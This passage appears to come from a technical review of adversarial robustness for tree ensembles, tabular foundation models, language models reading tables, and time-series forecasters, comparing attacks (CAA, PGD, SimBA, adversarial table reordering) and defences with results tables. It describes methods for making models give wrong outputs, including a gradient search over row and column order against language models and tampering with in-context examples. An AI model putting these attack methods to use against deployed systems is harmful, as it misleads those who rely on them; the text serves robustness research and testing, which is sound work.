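Adversarial training has had mixed results on trees. While training a boosted ensemble, Kantchelian and colleagues generated more than 11 million altered digits, each with up to 28 changed pixels. An attacker then had to change more pixels to fool the model, but the model became easier to fool when changes were measured by the other three distances. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*: boosting never revises earlier trees, so the ensemble keeps trees fitted before most of the altered examples were generated. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained their phishing models on rows altered by Square Attack. XGBoost's average accuracy under that attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, but the random forest's fell from 0.769 to 0.720.

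Chen, Zhang and colleagues changed how the trees choose their splits instead. Ordinary training scores every possible threshold on every column by how well it separates the classes, and keeps the best. The robust version assumes that an attacker can move each value by up to ε, so any row within ε of a threshold could end up on either side. It scores each threshold by the worst such arrangement:

robust score = min over allowed shifts of the ordinary score

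In their illustration with ten points, the best ordinary split classifies eight correctly, but all ten lie so close to the threshold that an attacker could make the split misclassify every one. A split on the other column classifies seven correctly whatever the attacker does, so the robust rule chooses it.

Finding the exact worst arrangement for every candidate split would take too long. For XGBoost, the method checks only four arrangements: no row moves, all the nearby rows go left, all go right, or they swap sides. The table gives results for the datasets on which exact search finished. Each data column is scaled from 0 to 1, and the last two columns of the table give the average smallest max-norm change that fools the model.

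| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Smallest change, ordinary | Smallest change, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| cod-rna | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| ijcnn1 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |

The method works on tables, but the gain was largest on images, where the smallest change that alters a prediction grew nearly fivefold with almost no loss of accuracy. This is probably because most pixels in these digits are close to black or white, so training can move a threshold to mid-grey without misplacing many images. Many table columns have no such gap between values. On two larger datasets, the exact search ran out of time, so the evidence of improvement there comes from a black-box attack. That attack can greatly overestimate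 the smallest change needed. For the ordinary digit model, it found an average change of 0.168, when the true minimum was 0.064.

A single ε for every column has the same weakness in training as in testing. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) let the developer set separate limits for raising and lowering each column, since an attacker can, for example, easily remove a digital signature from malware but not easily add one from Microsoft. Their algorithm also searches more thoroughly for the worst arrangement of the rows near a split, assigning them one at a time to whichever side makes the split worse. Even with a uniform ε, this increased the smallest change needed for a successful attack by an average of 1.25 times for boosted trees and 1.7 times for random forests, compared with the earlier robust method.

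They then trained 19 models to detect spam links on Twitter, using different cost limits. The best model was 10.6 times as costly to evade as one trained normally, and was more accurate than models trained with a uniform ε. Wider limits generally reduced accuracy and did not always make evasion more costly, so developers still have to tune them. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes two later methods with similar flexibility. TREANT accepts rules that describe what an attacker can do, but is slow because it runs an iterative solver for every split. GROOT is faster because it computes the worst case directly, but it accepts only a fixed range of change for each column.

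## Attacks on tabular foundation models

The foundation models in the previous section need no training on a new table, because users supply labelled rows from it along with the rows they want to classify. Those labelled rows contain most of the information about the task, so attackers have a new reason to find out what is in them, and defenders can also protect the model by changing them.

### How TabPFN and TabICL predict

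TabPFN and TabICL are transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. During pretraining, they learned to predict the labels of some rows in a table from the other rows and their labels. The tables were artificial, generated by a program from random networks of causes and effects.

To classify a new loan, the user gives the model a set of past loans with known outcomes, called the context, and the new loan, called the query. The model processes them together and returns a probability for each outcome without changing its parameters. This is called in-context learning, and a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt in the same way.

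Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, looked for simple rules that reproduce these predictions on 49 datasets. For TabPFNv2, the second version of TabPFN, a weighted vote comes close:

p(c) ≈ sum of aᵢ over the context rows i with label c

Here aᵢ is the attention weight of context row i in one late layer, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose three past loans have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first borrower repaid. The vote then gives the new loan a 60% chance of repayment. Across the datasets, the vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with TabPFNv2's own. When Biloš and colleagues made all the weights in that layer equal, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the same as always choosing the most common label.

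A different rule nearly matches the accuracy of TabICLv2, which turns each row into a list of numbers. The rule averages these lists within each class and assigns each query to the class with the nearest average. It was 85.4% accurate, compared with 86.4% for the full model. Applying the same rule to TabPFNv2 lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points.

Under both rules, an attack succeeds if it makes the query more similar, by the model's own measure, to labelled rows of the wrong class. The models are differentiable, so gradient attacks can search for such changes.

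### Direct attacks on three datasets

Djilani and colleagues, who ran the transfer attacks on trees described in the previous section, also attacked TabPFNv2 and the first version of TabICL directly. They did not test newer models such as TabICLv2 and Mitra, which Biloš and colleagues included in the milder tests described below.

Djilani and colleagues used the credit, phishing and intensive-care data from *Tabular Bench*. They left out the botnet and malware tables, which have more than 500 columns, too many for TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Each context had at most 10,000 rows, a small sample of the roughly 915,000 training loans in the credit data. TabICL can in theory take 500,000 rows, but it did not scale past 10,000 in these experiments. To avoid an unlucky sample, they drew ten, with and without balancing the two classes, and kept the one that worked best for TabPFNv2 on validation data.

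The attack was CAA, which obeys the rules of each table and combines a gradient attack, CAPGD, with a genetic search. It changes only the query x and leaves the context C alone:

max over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ | C), y)

The attacks could change each input by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. As in *Tabular Bench*, robust accuracy is measured only on the class the attacker wants to escape, such as bad loans. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, with four specialised models for comparison.

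| Model | Credit, no attack | Credit, CAA | Phishing, no attack | Phishing, CAA | Intensive care, no attack | Intensive care, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 97.1 | 25.2 | 70.7 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 96.7 | 20.2 | 75.5 | 30.5 |
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 93.3 | 56.9 | 77.6 | 63.6 |
| RLN | 68.1 | 0.0 | 94.4 | 10.6 | 77.5 | 60.9 |
| TabNet | 67.5 | 0.3 | 93.4 | 9.1 | 79.7 | 5.5 |
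| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 97.4 | 16.3 | 80.4 | 35.7 |

Djilani and colleagues' conclusion that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones holds only in comparison with the most robust specialised models, above all STG. Of the nine models they tested, the two foundation models ranked fourth and fifth for robustness on the credit and phishing data, and sixth and seventh on the intensive-care data. On the credit data, four of the five specialised neural networks did worse than both. On HELOC, a fourth dataset of homeowners' credit histories, TabPFNv2 fell from 73.5% to 0.3% under attack and TabICL from 70.9% to 10.9%.

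Testing with only CAPGD, the gradient half of CAA, would have made the models look much more robust. On phishing data, TabICL's accuracy was 82.9% under CAPGD but 20.2% under the full attack. For TabPFNv2 on the same data, Djilani and colleagues reported 91.2% under CAPGD in an earlier version of the paper and 47.6% in the current one, although the results under the full attack hardly differ (26.5% and 25.2%). They mention that TabPFNv2 is sometimes numerically unstable, which may partly explain the change in the CAPGD result.

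### What the attacker needs to know

Anyone can download these models, so an attacker who knows which one a bank uses already has its parameters. The attacker may not have the context, and Djilani and colleagues measured how much this matters. On credit data, TabPFNv2's robust accuracy was 9.2% when the attacker computed perturbations with the model's exact context. It was 32.6% when the attacker used 10,000 loans drawn afresh from the same training data, and 46.0% when the attacker had only a tenth of the exact context. Hiding the context helped far less on the intensive-care data, where the three figures were 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9%.

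Even on credit data, keeping the model and its context secret is a weak defence against an attacker who has many similar loans. In the earlier version of the paper, a direct attack cut TabPFNv2's accuracy to 7.5%. Perturbations computed on a copy of TabPFNv2 with a different sample of loans cut it to 21.5%, and perturbations computed on VIME, a specialised network, cut it to 5.5%. The attacker therefore needs neither the bank's context nor the same kind of model. Because the VIME perturbations lowered accuracy further than the direct attack did, the direct attack must have missed some valid perturbations, as with the random forest in the previous section.

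An attacker might also tamper with the context. Djilani and colleagues cite work by Anwar and colleagues on much simpler transformers, in which changing one labelled example could force any prediction the attacker wanted. Djilani and colleagues left such attacks on TabPFN and TabICL to later work.

### Changing the weights or the context

Djilani and colleagues tried two defences. Both begin by splitting the labelled rows into parts. Each part in turn serves as the queries, with the others as the context, and an attack perturbs the queries within a budget of 0.3.

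The first defence, adversarial fine-tuning, is ordinary adversarial training, which adjusts the model's parameters. The second, adversarial in-context learning, keeps the parameters fixed and replaces the original rows in the context with perturbed versions that have the correct labels. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds, perturbing the original rows each time so that the total change stays within the perturbation budget.

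For example, the attack might alter an unpaid loan until the model approves it. The altered loan then enters the context, still labelled "unpaid". If an attacker later submits a similar application, the altered loan counts towards rejecting it. That explanation fits the voting rule that Biloš and colleagues found in TabPFNv2, but neither study tested it.

The table shows robust accuracy in per cent under CAA with a budget of 0.5. Both defences used CAA to perturb the rows.

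| Model and data | No defence | Fine-tuned weights | Perturbed context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, credit | 9.0 | 12.0 | 41.2 |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 25.2 | 31.2 | 69.4 |
| TabPFNv2, intensive care | 30.8 | 31.1 | 51.5 |
| TabICL, credit | 10.2 | 20.4 | 39.6 |
| TabICL, phishing | 20.2 | 22.6 | 75.6 |
| TabICL, intensive care | 30.5 | 32.2 | 54.7 |

Changing the context worked better in every case, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary rows. TabPFNv2's overall accuracy on credit data fell from 68.1% to 67.5%, and the largest drop across the three datasets was 2.1 percentage points. The models therefore did not gain robustness by putting nearly every row in one class, as TabNet did in *Tabular Bench*.

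The defence was much weaker when Djilani and colleagues perturbed the context with CAPGD alone. On phishing data, TabPFNv2's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 94.7% under CAPGD but only from 25.2% to 25.9% under CAA, which looks like gradient masking.

The best results need the same scrutiny, because they come from defending and testing with the same attack. After the stronger defence, CAPGD alone lowered TabPFNv2's phishing accuracy only from 96.2% to 96.1%. The score of 69.4% therefore depends almost entirely on how well the genetic search works, and that search has missed many valid perturbations in other experiments. Running the search for longer, or trying perturbations computed on VIME, would be a harder test.

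Djilani and colleagues also prove that their method converges, meaning that the context eventually stops changing. The proof assumes that each replacement lowers the expected loss under attack, which is much of what a user would want proved. It does not guarantee how robust the final context is.

Some specialised networks remain more robust than the foundation models after ordinary adversarial training. On credit data, TabTransformer reached 69.9% and RLN 63.0%, well above either foundation model. The order reversed on HELOC, where the perturbed context raised TabPFNv2 to 35.4% and TabICL to 40.8%, while the best specialised network, RLN, reached 24.5%. This excludes TabNet, which put every applicant in the same class.

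Other researchers apply adversarial training during pretraining. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses it to choose the synthetic datasets. APT, another model that Djilani and colleagues describe, learns from synthetic tables whose generators keep making them harder. Such training aims to improve accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of tables rather than resistance to a small change in one row.

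### Two scores for one network

Djilani and colleagues give two different scores for adversarially trained STG. In their introduction, they describe it as a far more robust model that scores 81.5% on credit data, but in their results they report 13.4%. Simonetto and colleagues report 12.1% in *Tabular Bench*.

The likely cause is synthetic training data. The 81.5% figure comes from the earlier version of the paper, where a results table lists each specialised network with the defence that made it most robust. In *Tabular Bench*, STG scored 81.2% when Simonetto and colleagues combined adversarial training with synthetic rows generated by CTGAN. The old number seems to have stayed in the introduction after the table changed.

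The gap between 12.1% and 81.2% mostly reflects how many loans each version of STG rejects. With adversarial training alone, STG caught only 15.6% of bad loans before any attack, so its robust accuracy could not exceed that. With CTGAN's rows it caught 82.0%, but its overall accuracy was 50.5%, which implies that it also rejected about 58% of good loans. CAA lowered the share of bad loans caught by only 3.5 percentage points in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

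The two versions rank loans by risk about equally well. Given a random bad loan and a random good loan, the first version scores the bad loan as riskier 67.9% of the time and the second 70.0% of the time. A fairer comparison would set each model's cut-off so that all reject the same share of good loans, and then attack them.

### Preset damage and irrelevant columns

TabPFN looks much more robust in tests that damage the data in preset ways. Biloš and colleagues damaged the context in eight ways on 24 datasets, and designed some of these to exploit the voting and averaging rules. With undamaged context, each foundation model was about 88% accurate. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the eight kinds of damage.

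| Damage | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding with noise | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Wrong labels on the most central rows | −3.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| Smooth exponential stretching of values | −2.2 | −2.3 | −2.5 |
| Ranks in place of values | −8.0 | −10.1 | −0.4 |
| Reweighting of high- and low-variance directions | −8.3 | −5.0 | −8.9 |

The other three kinds lowered each model's score by less than two points. Replacing values with ranks turns incomes of 20,000, 30,000 and 1,000,000 dollars into 1, 2 and 3. A decision tree could still make the same splits because the order stays the same. But the distances between rows change, and TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 depend on similarity between rows. Mitra was almost unaffected because it first converts each column to quantiles, which depend only on order.

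Biloš and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network on the same damaged data. The ranks and the wrong labels on central rows hurt TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 more than they hurt this network. The other six kinds of damage hurt the ordinary network at least as much, so they are not evidence of a weakness specific to foundation models.

Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested TabPFN on artificial tables in which only two columns carried information about the label. With six columns of random numbers added, TabPFN correctly ranked a random pair of rows from different classes 97.4% of the time. This rate stayed high and stable as they widened the table to 512 columns, and it did not drop when up to 128 of those columns were distorted copies of the two useful ones. They report that TabPFN also coped with wrong labels on as many as 35% of the rows.

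As more random columns were added, the two useful columns continued to receive the highest attention weights, which helps explain the result. The test favoured TabPFN, though, because the model had been pretrained on artificial tables and the label depended on only two columns. On the 24 datasets that Biloš and colleagues used, padding with noise did slightly lower TabPFNv2's accuracy.

These findings are consistent with a robust accuracy of 9% on credit data. A model that ignores irrelevant columns is still vulnerable to an attacker who changes the relevant ones. Preset corruptions are also the same for every query, while CAA searches for a change that fools the model on one particular row.

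Suppose that one in 1,000 permitted changes to a loan application would fool the model. A single random change would then fool it 0.1% of the time, which would barely affect its average accuracy. With the settings in *Tabular Bench*, the genetic search in CAA tries 100 candidates in each of 100 generations. Even if it chose those 10,000 candidates at random, the probability that at least one would fool the model is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 99.99%.

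## Reordering and rewriting tables, a test borrowed from text

The attacks on tables described so far change values, so the tester has to decide how large a change to allow and whether the correct answer stays the same. Researchers who test language models often avoid setting a size limit by changing an input's form but not its meaning. For example, they reword a question and check whether the model's answer changes. People can still disagree about whether a rewording kept the meaning, as they did over TextFooler's word swaps.

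This test is safer on tables, because the order of rows and columns in most tables carries no meaning. A loan application describes the same borrower whether the income column comes before or after the debt column, so the correct decision stays the same. The tester does not need to know that decision, because two different answers about the same borrower cannot both be right. The tester also has many rewrites to try, since ten columns alone can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders.

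The design of conventional models makes them almost insensitive to order, provided that the developer reorders the columns in the training data and the new rows in the same way. Linear regression multiplies each column by a weight and adds the results, so column order doesn't affect its predictions. In a random forest, a new order can change which columns each tree draws. *Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) found that, on artificial data, reordering the columns changed the forest's average error by 0.01%. Reordering the rows changed it by 0.15%, about as much as the 0.14% change from retraining on identical data with a different random seed.

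### Language models as predictors

People also use language models to make numerical predictions, by writing labelled rows into the prompt as text. Liu and colleagues tested this on an easy task, in which the target is a weighted sum of ten columns plus a little noise. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 10, 20 or 500 examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned it on 4,000. They then made five changes that should not matter:

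- renaming the columns from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on
- shuffling the columns
- rounding the values from 15 decimal places to 10
- writing the data as JSON, a format with labelled fields, instead of sentences
- reversing the examples or, for the fine-tuned model, changing the order of training

The table shows how far each change moved the average error on 1,000 new rows, in per cent of the original error.

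| Change | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column names | 26.1 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 2.2 |
| Column order | 3.5 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 0.1 |
| Decimal places | 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Format | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 23.8 |
| Row order | 34.0 | 25.9 | 9.8 | 5.1 |

The effects follow no clear pattern, so a user cannot predict which change will matter. They were sometimes larger when the columns had skewed values instead of bell-shaped ones. With ten skewed examples, renaming the columns changed the error by 82%. Reversing the order of those examples raised the error from 0.87 to 1.48, almost as high as the 1.59 from always predicting the average.

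Errors can rise on some rows and fall on others, so the predictions can change even when the number in the table is small. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared individual predictions with those from a second run of the unchanged prompt. In all but two settings, the rewrites changed the predictions clearly more than the rerun did.

Adding a sentence to tell the model that the examples were in no particular order did not solve the problem. It reduced the effect of reversal from 69% to 44% with ten examples, but increased it from 2% to 6% with 500. In Llama-3-8B, an open model on which the changes had effects of up to 10%, the first and last examples received the most attention, as did the first and last columns within each example. A column's influence may depend partly on its position, though nobody tested this by altering the attention.

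### Column order in TabPFN

TabPFN reads numbers instead of text, and its developers tried to make it insensitive to order. In 100 repetitions of the same task, Liu and colleagues found that column order changed its average error by 3.0% with 20 labelled rows and by 0.75% with 4,000. Row order changed it by 0.20% with 4,000 rows, close to the random forest's 0.15%. They consider even small effects unacceptable and compare TabPFN to a calculator whose total depends on the order of the numbers. The column effect is harder to excuse, but their standard seems too strict for row order, since a random forest is about as unstable.

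Biloš and colleagues ran a similar test on real classification data. They split each dataset into context and query rows in five ways and shuffled the columns three times for each split, which gave 15 accuracies per dataset for each model. TabPFNv2's best and worst accuracies on a dataset differed by a median of 2.67 percentage points and a maximum of 8.02. For TabICLv2, the median was 1.54 points and the maximum 5.33.

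These gaps probably overstate the effect of column order, because the 15 runs also differ in which rows the model had to classify. In a more direct comparison, using the same rows, an average of 98.2% of each model's predicted classes stayed the same after the columns were reordered. Changing 1.8% of the predictions can raise or lower accuracy by at most 1.8 points. On one dataset, though, only 78.0% of TabPFNv2's predictions stayed the same. Reordering the rows changed no predicted class.

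Biloš and colleagues traced TabPFNv2's sensitivity to a code that it adds to each group of columns:

code = W · p + b

Here p represents the group's position, W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a learned constant. Setting W to zero gave every group the same code, but accuracy stayed at 85.4%. Removing b as well cut accuracy to 33.8%.

This remedy covers only swaps within a pair of columns and changes in the order of whole pairs, because TabPFNv2 processes columns in pairs. In nine checks on artificial tables, predictions stayed within a small tolerance in six when whole pairs moved, and in none when columns moved freely. The models' developers instead reduce the problem by averaging predictions over several column orders, which takes more computing.

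Position codes help a model tell columns apart. In the balance-scale dataset, four columns contain the same five values, all equally common. A model that treats each row as an unordered set of values cannot distinguish two rows that have the same values in different columns, even if their labels differ. When Biloš and colleagues removed the position code from the first version of TabICL, its accuracy on this dataset fell from 98.7% to 49.3%. But a model can ignore column order and still be accurate. Mitra has no position codes and gives practically the same predictions in any column order, yet it scores 96%. Biloš and colleagues suggest that this is because Mitra uses the labels from an early stage and does not compress each row into a single vector.

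### Searching for the worst order

In table question answering, a language model receives a table as text along with a question, such as which sports competition had the largest average attendance. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, searched for the arrangement of the table that most increases the model's loss on the correct answer:

max over P and R of L(P · T · R, question, answer)

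T is the table, P reorders its rows, and R reorders its columns, while the header stays on top. Even a table with eight rows and eight columns has 1.6 billion arrangements, too many to try one by one.

The search therefore begins with "soft" orders, in which the first position might hold a blend of 70% of one row, 20% of another and 10% of a third. A language model can process the blend because it represents words as lists of numbers. Gradient steps adjust the percentages to increase the loss, and a penalty pushes each percentage towards 0 or 100. At the end, a matching algorithm picks the real order closest to the soft one, much like the projection in PGD. The search takes about ten seconds per question.

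Dong and colleagues attacked ten open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They had no access to the gradients of GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5, so they attacked these two models with an evolutionary search that used 30 queries per question. A separate language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for agreement with the reference answer. The table shows average scores on WTQ, a set of questions about tables that average ten rows and five columns.

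| Model | Original order | One random order | Worst of 20 random orders | Order found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Averaged over the ten open models, the score was 0.28 in the original order, 0.20 in a random order and 0.13 in the order found by gradient search. A single random shuffle lowered the score by more than half as much as the search did. For images, random noise is far weaker than an attack of the same size. For table order, a tester can learn a lot from a few shuffles without any optimisation.

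The numbers may overstate the problem for two reasons. The lowest of 20 scores would be lower than a single score even if only chance varied the answers, and the comparison has no baseline in which the unchanged table is sent 20 times. Some shuffles may also destroy information. Dong and colleagues removed questions that depend on order by searching for words such as "first" and "last", which excluded 3.0% of WTQ but nothing from TATQA, whose tables come from financial documents. Such tables often list items under a heading, and a shuffle can separate the items from it. On TATQA, GPT-4o scored 0.96 in the original order and 0.95 with the rows reversed, which keeps neighbouring rows together, but 0.68 after a random shuffle of rows and columns. Reversing only the columns lowered the score to 0.78, so moving the columns explains part of that drop.

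Reordering columns generally did more harm than reordering rows, probably because the text presents the table row by row, so moving one column changes the sequence inside every row. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with a lookup experiment. Three models had to find a value in one column and return the value from another column in the same row. On tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, row-by-row text beat column-by-column text by 42 to 54 percentage points. With 4 rows and 64 columns, column-by-column text was better by 35 to 59 points. When the text ran row by row, the models tended to find the right row but the wrong column.

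### Newer language models

*MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025) collected 28,136 questions about real tables and tested four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with the tables shuffled. Shuffling lowered all four models' scores. Shuffling columns again did more damage than shuffling rows, even though the three leftmost columns stayed in place to preserve the tables' meaning. The choice of Markdown, CSV or JSON format affected these models less than earlier ones.

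*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) is the most careful test of recent models. It compares three ordinary language models, including GPT-6 Luna, with four "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. One task was to classify single rows from ten datasets. Shuffling or reversing the columns altered 15–23% of each model's classifications, and changing the format altered 12–21%.

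Overall scores barely moved for some models and changed by up to seven points for others, because many of the changes in individual answers cancelled out. If a new column order corrects eight out of 100 decisions and makes eight right ones wrong, accuracy stays the same although 16 people receive a different decision. Testers should therefore report how many answers change as well as any change in accuracy.

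Zhang and colleagues also repeated identical requests to separate the effect of rewriting from chance. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a decision model from OpenAI, always gave the same answer to identical requests, but 39.6% of its classifications changed under at least one of six kinds of table rewrite. The figure was 31.8% for Qwen3.8-27B and 35.5% for the much older Llama-3.3-70B, so newer models are not clearly more stable on this task. On anomaly detection, Qwen3.8-27B was much more stable than Llama-3.3-70B, with 23.3% of its answers changing compared with 53.4%.

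Most of the changes affected borderline cases. In the quarter of rows where the decision model Jev was most confident, only 0.9% of decisions changed under at least one rewrite. A user could therefore send low-confidence cases to a person for review. This works less well for GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which changed 15.5% of its most confident verdicts when checking claims against tables.

Models that write code to analyse a table should depend less on its layout, because a program can look up a column by name. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a Python environment and rewrote tasks in 12 ways that kept the answer the same. Claude-Sonnet-5, the most robust model, failed 9.1% of the rewritten versions of tasks it had solved. Reordering was among the least disruptive rewrites. The models had more trouble with extra rows marked as not being observations, and with information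 split across several tables. Some failures may be due to chance, since a model can solve a task once and fail it the next time.

Another remedy gives the language model a separate summary of the table's structure. In *RoTA*, Zeng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) added three learned inputs that represent the cells, rows and columns. When they shuffled both rows and columns in the text, 55.0% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 50.6% for an earlier method of the same kind, so many answers still depended on the order.

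### What a stable answer leaves open

Reordering a table needs no perturbation budget, and when order carries no meaning, every reordered table is valid. But a model can pass this test perfectly and still be easy to attack through changes to the table's values. XGBoost's predictions, for example, barely change when columns are reordered, but it did badly under the CAA attack on credit data.

A developer can also pass the test without improving the model, by sorting the columns alphabetically before every request. The answer would then be the same for every incoming order, but the sorting rule is arbitrary, and a different one might change the decision for some borrowers. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that the software for the decision model Clef sorts the answer options, which accounts for part of the model's stability when they reversed the options.

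In many applications, an attacker could not exploit column order. A loan applicant, for example, usually cannot change the order because the bank's software fixes it, though someone who supplies a whole spreadsheet or report can. For the bank, the test mainly measures how much its decisions depend on an arbitrary column order.

The test works only where order carries no meaning, so Zhang and colleagues had to exclude claims about a row's position when they tested row order. In a time series, order is part of the data, so swapping a power grid's morning and evening readings changes what the data mean.

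## Attacks on forecasting models

A forecasting model takes a window of recent measurements, such as the last 96 hours of load on a power grid, and predicts values for the hours ahead. Many forecasters are neural networks with real-number inputs, so FGSM and PGD run on them as easily as on time-series classifiers. The tester still has to decide what counts as a successful attack, because forecasts vary in accuracy rather than being simply right or wrong.

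### When the output is a curve

A forecast has no label to flip, so robust accuracy does not apply. Testers measure how much the error grows instead, and the attack usually maximises the mean squared error over the H steps of the forecast:

L = (1/H) · Σₕ (ŷₕ − yₕ)²

Here ŷₕ is the forecast and yₕ the true value h steps ahead. A real attacker does not know the true values, because they lie in the future. Attacks therefore usually replace yₕ with the model's own forecast for the unaltered series and push the new forecast as far from it as they can. Before any change, the two forecasts are identical, so the squared error and its gradient are both zero. FGSM would leave the series unchanged, and PGD needs a random start to get a nonzero gradient.

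Small changes can have large effects because errors build up along the curve. Take a very simple forecaster that extends the latest trend in a straight line:

forecast for h steps ahead = last reading + h · (last reading − previous reading)

A forecaster that extends a straight line through the last two readings, 100 and 102, predicts 104, then 106, and reaches 198 after 48 steps. An attacker can reverse the trend by moving each reading by 1.5, to 101.5 and 100.5. The forecaster then predicts 99.5, then 98.5, and reaches 52.5 after 48 steps.

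In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a curve for the model to predict, such as a reversed trend, and minimises the distance between the model's forecast and that curve.

The first attacks on forecasting models were image attacks with a new loss. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) report in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* that Mode and Hoque used FGSM and the basic iterative method on three kinds of network in 2020, and that Heinrich and colleagues used PGD on wind-power forecasts. Wu and colleagues also borrowed from text attacks. They masked time steps to find which ones mattered and perturbed only those, much as TextFooler ranks words by deleting them. *Fre-CW* (2025) adapts a classification attack to steer forecasts, with one loss on the values and another on their frequencies. According to its survey of earlier work, most attack designs still come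 from image attacks.

### Six foundation models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six forecasters that their developers had pretrained on many series: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. They used eight datasets and gave each model a window of 128 readings. The perturbation budget limits both how many readings change and how far each one moves:

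‖δ‖₀ ≤ r · 128 and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

With r = 0.25, the attack may alter 32 readings. By default these are the last 32, because readings close to the forecast had the most influence, as in the straight-line example. The main results are averages over values of r and ε from 0.25 to 1.

The white-box attack was PGD with 300 steps. The main black-box attack was SimBA, which needs only the model's forecasts. It picks a direction at random from a fixed set, tries a small step forwards and then backwards, and keeps a step if it increases the loss. A direction can be a single reading, a slow wave across the whole window, or a wavelet, which is a pattern confined to part of the window. Attacks using wavelets worsened the forecasts most.

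To compare models with different ordinary errors, Zhang and colleagues defined the relative error deviation (RED):

RED = (E_adv − E_raw) / (E_raw + c)

E_raw is the error before the attack, E_adv is the error after it, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An attack with no effect has a RED of 0, and one that doubles the error has a RED of 1. The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values.

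The paper's pseudocode compares both forecasts with the model's own unaltered forecast. That would make E_raw zero and every RED enormous, so the published results presumably use the true future values instead. SimBA's RED of −0.01 for UniTS on US births confirms this. The negative value means that the attack slightly improved the forecast, which would be impossible under the pseudocode's comparison because the unaltered forecast would already have zero error.

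The table shows the RED for three of the models.

| Data | TimesFM, PGD | TimesFM, SimBA | TimeMoE, PGD | TimeMoE, SimBA | UniTS, PGD | UniTS, SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle road traffic | 27.45 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Business computing | 14.59 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Electricity | 27.25 | 1.45 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Transformers (ETT1) | 32.45 | 1.66 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
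| Sales | 45.28 | 3.99 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 1.46 | 0.23 |
| Weather in Jena | 38.32 | 2.19 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Solar power | 48.79 | 3.03 | 0.65 | 1.43 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| US births | 30.28 | 3.16 | 0.81 | 1.60 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

A RED of 48.79 means that PGD multiplied TimesFM's error on solar power by about 50. The error was 36% of the average solar output before the attack, which implies roughly 18 times the average output afterwards. On US births, the error was only 2% before the attack, so a RED of 30.28 implies about 60% afterwards. Both forecasts would be useless, but an operator would probably notice the absurd solar forecast, while the births forecast might seem plausible. RED does not show this difference, and it also makes inaccurate models look more robust, because the same added error is a smaller multiple of a large starting error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RED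 can exaggerate an attack on a very accurate model, and also plot the absolute errors.

TimesFM's error before the attack was close to that of UniTS on most of the datasets, so the measure alone does not explain TimesFM's weakness. Preset faults also hurt foundation models badly in *TS-Fault* (2026), where TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were the three most fragile of 21 forecasters.

### TimeMoE and gradient masking

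On all eight datasets, SimBA, which has no access to the gradients, did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did. On the weather data, TimeMoE's RED was ten times as high under SimBA as under PGD. A test with PGD alone would make TimeMoE look like the most robust of the four models on which PGD ran, because it had the lowest RED on five datasets. Under SimBA, it did worse than both UniTS and Moirai on seven.

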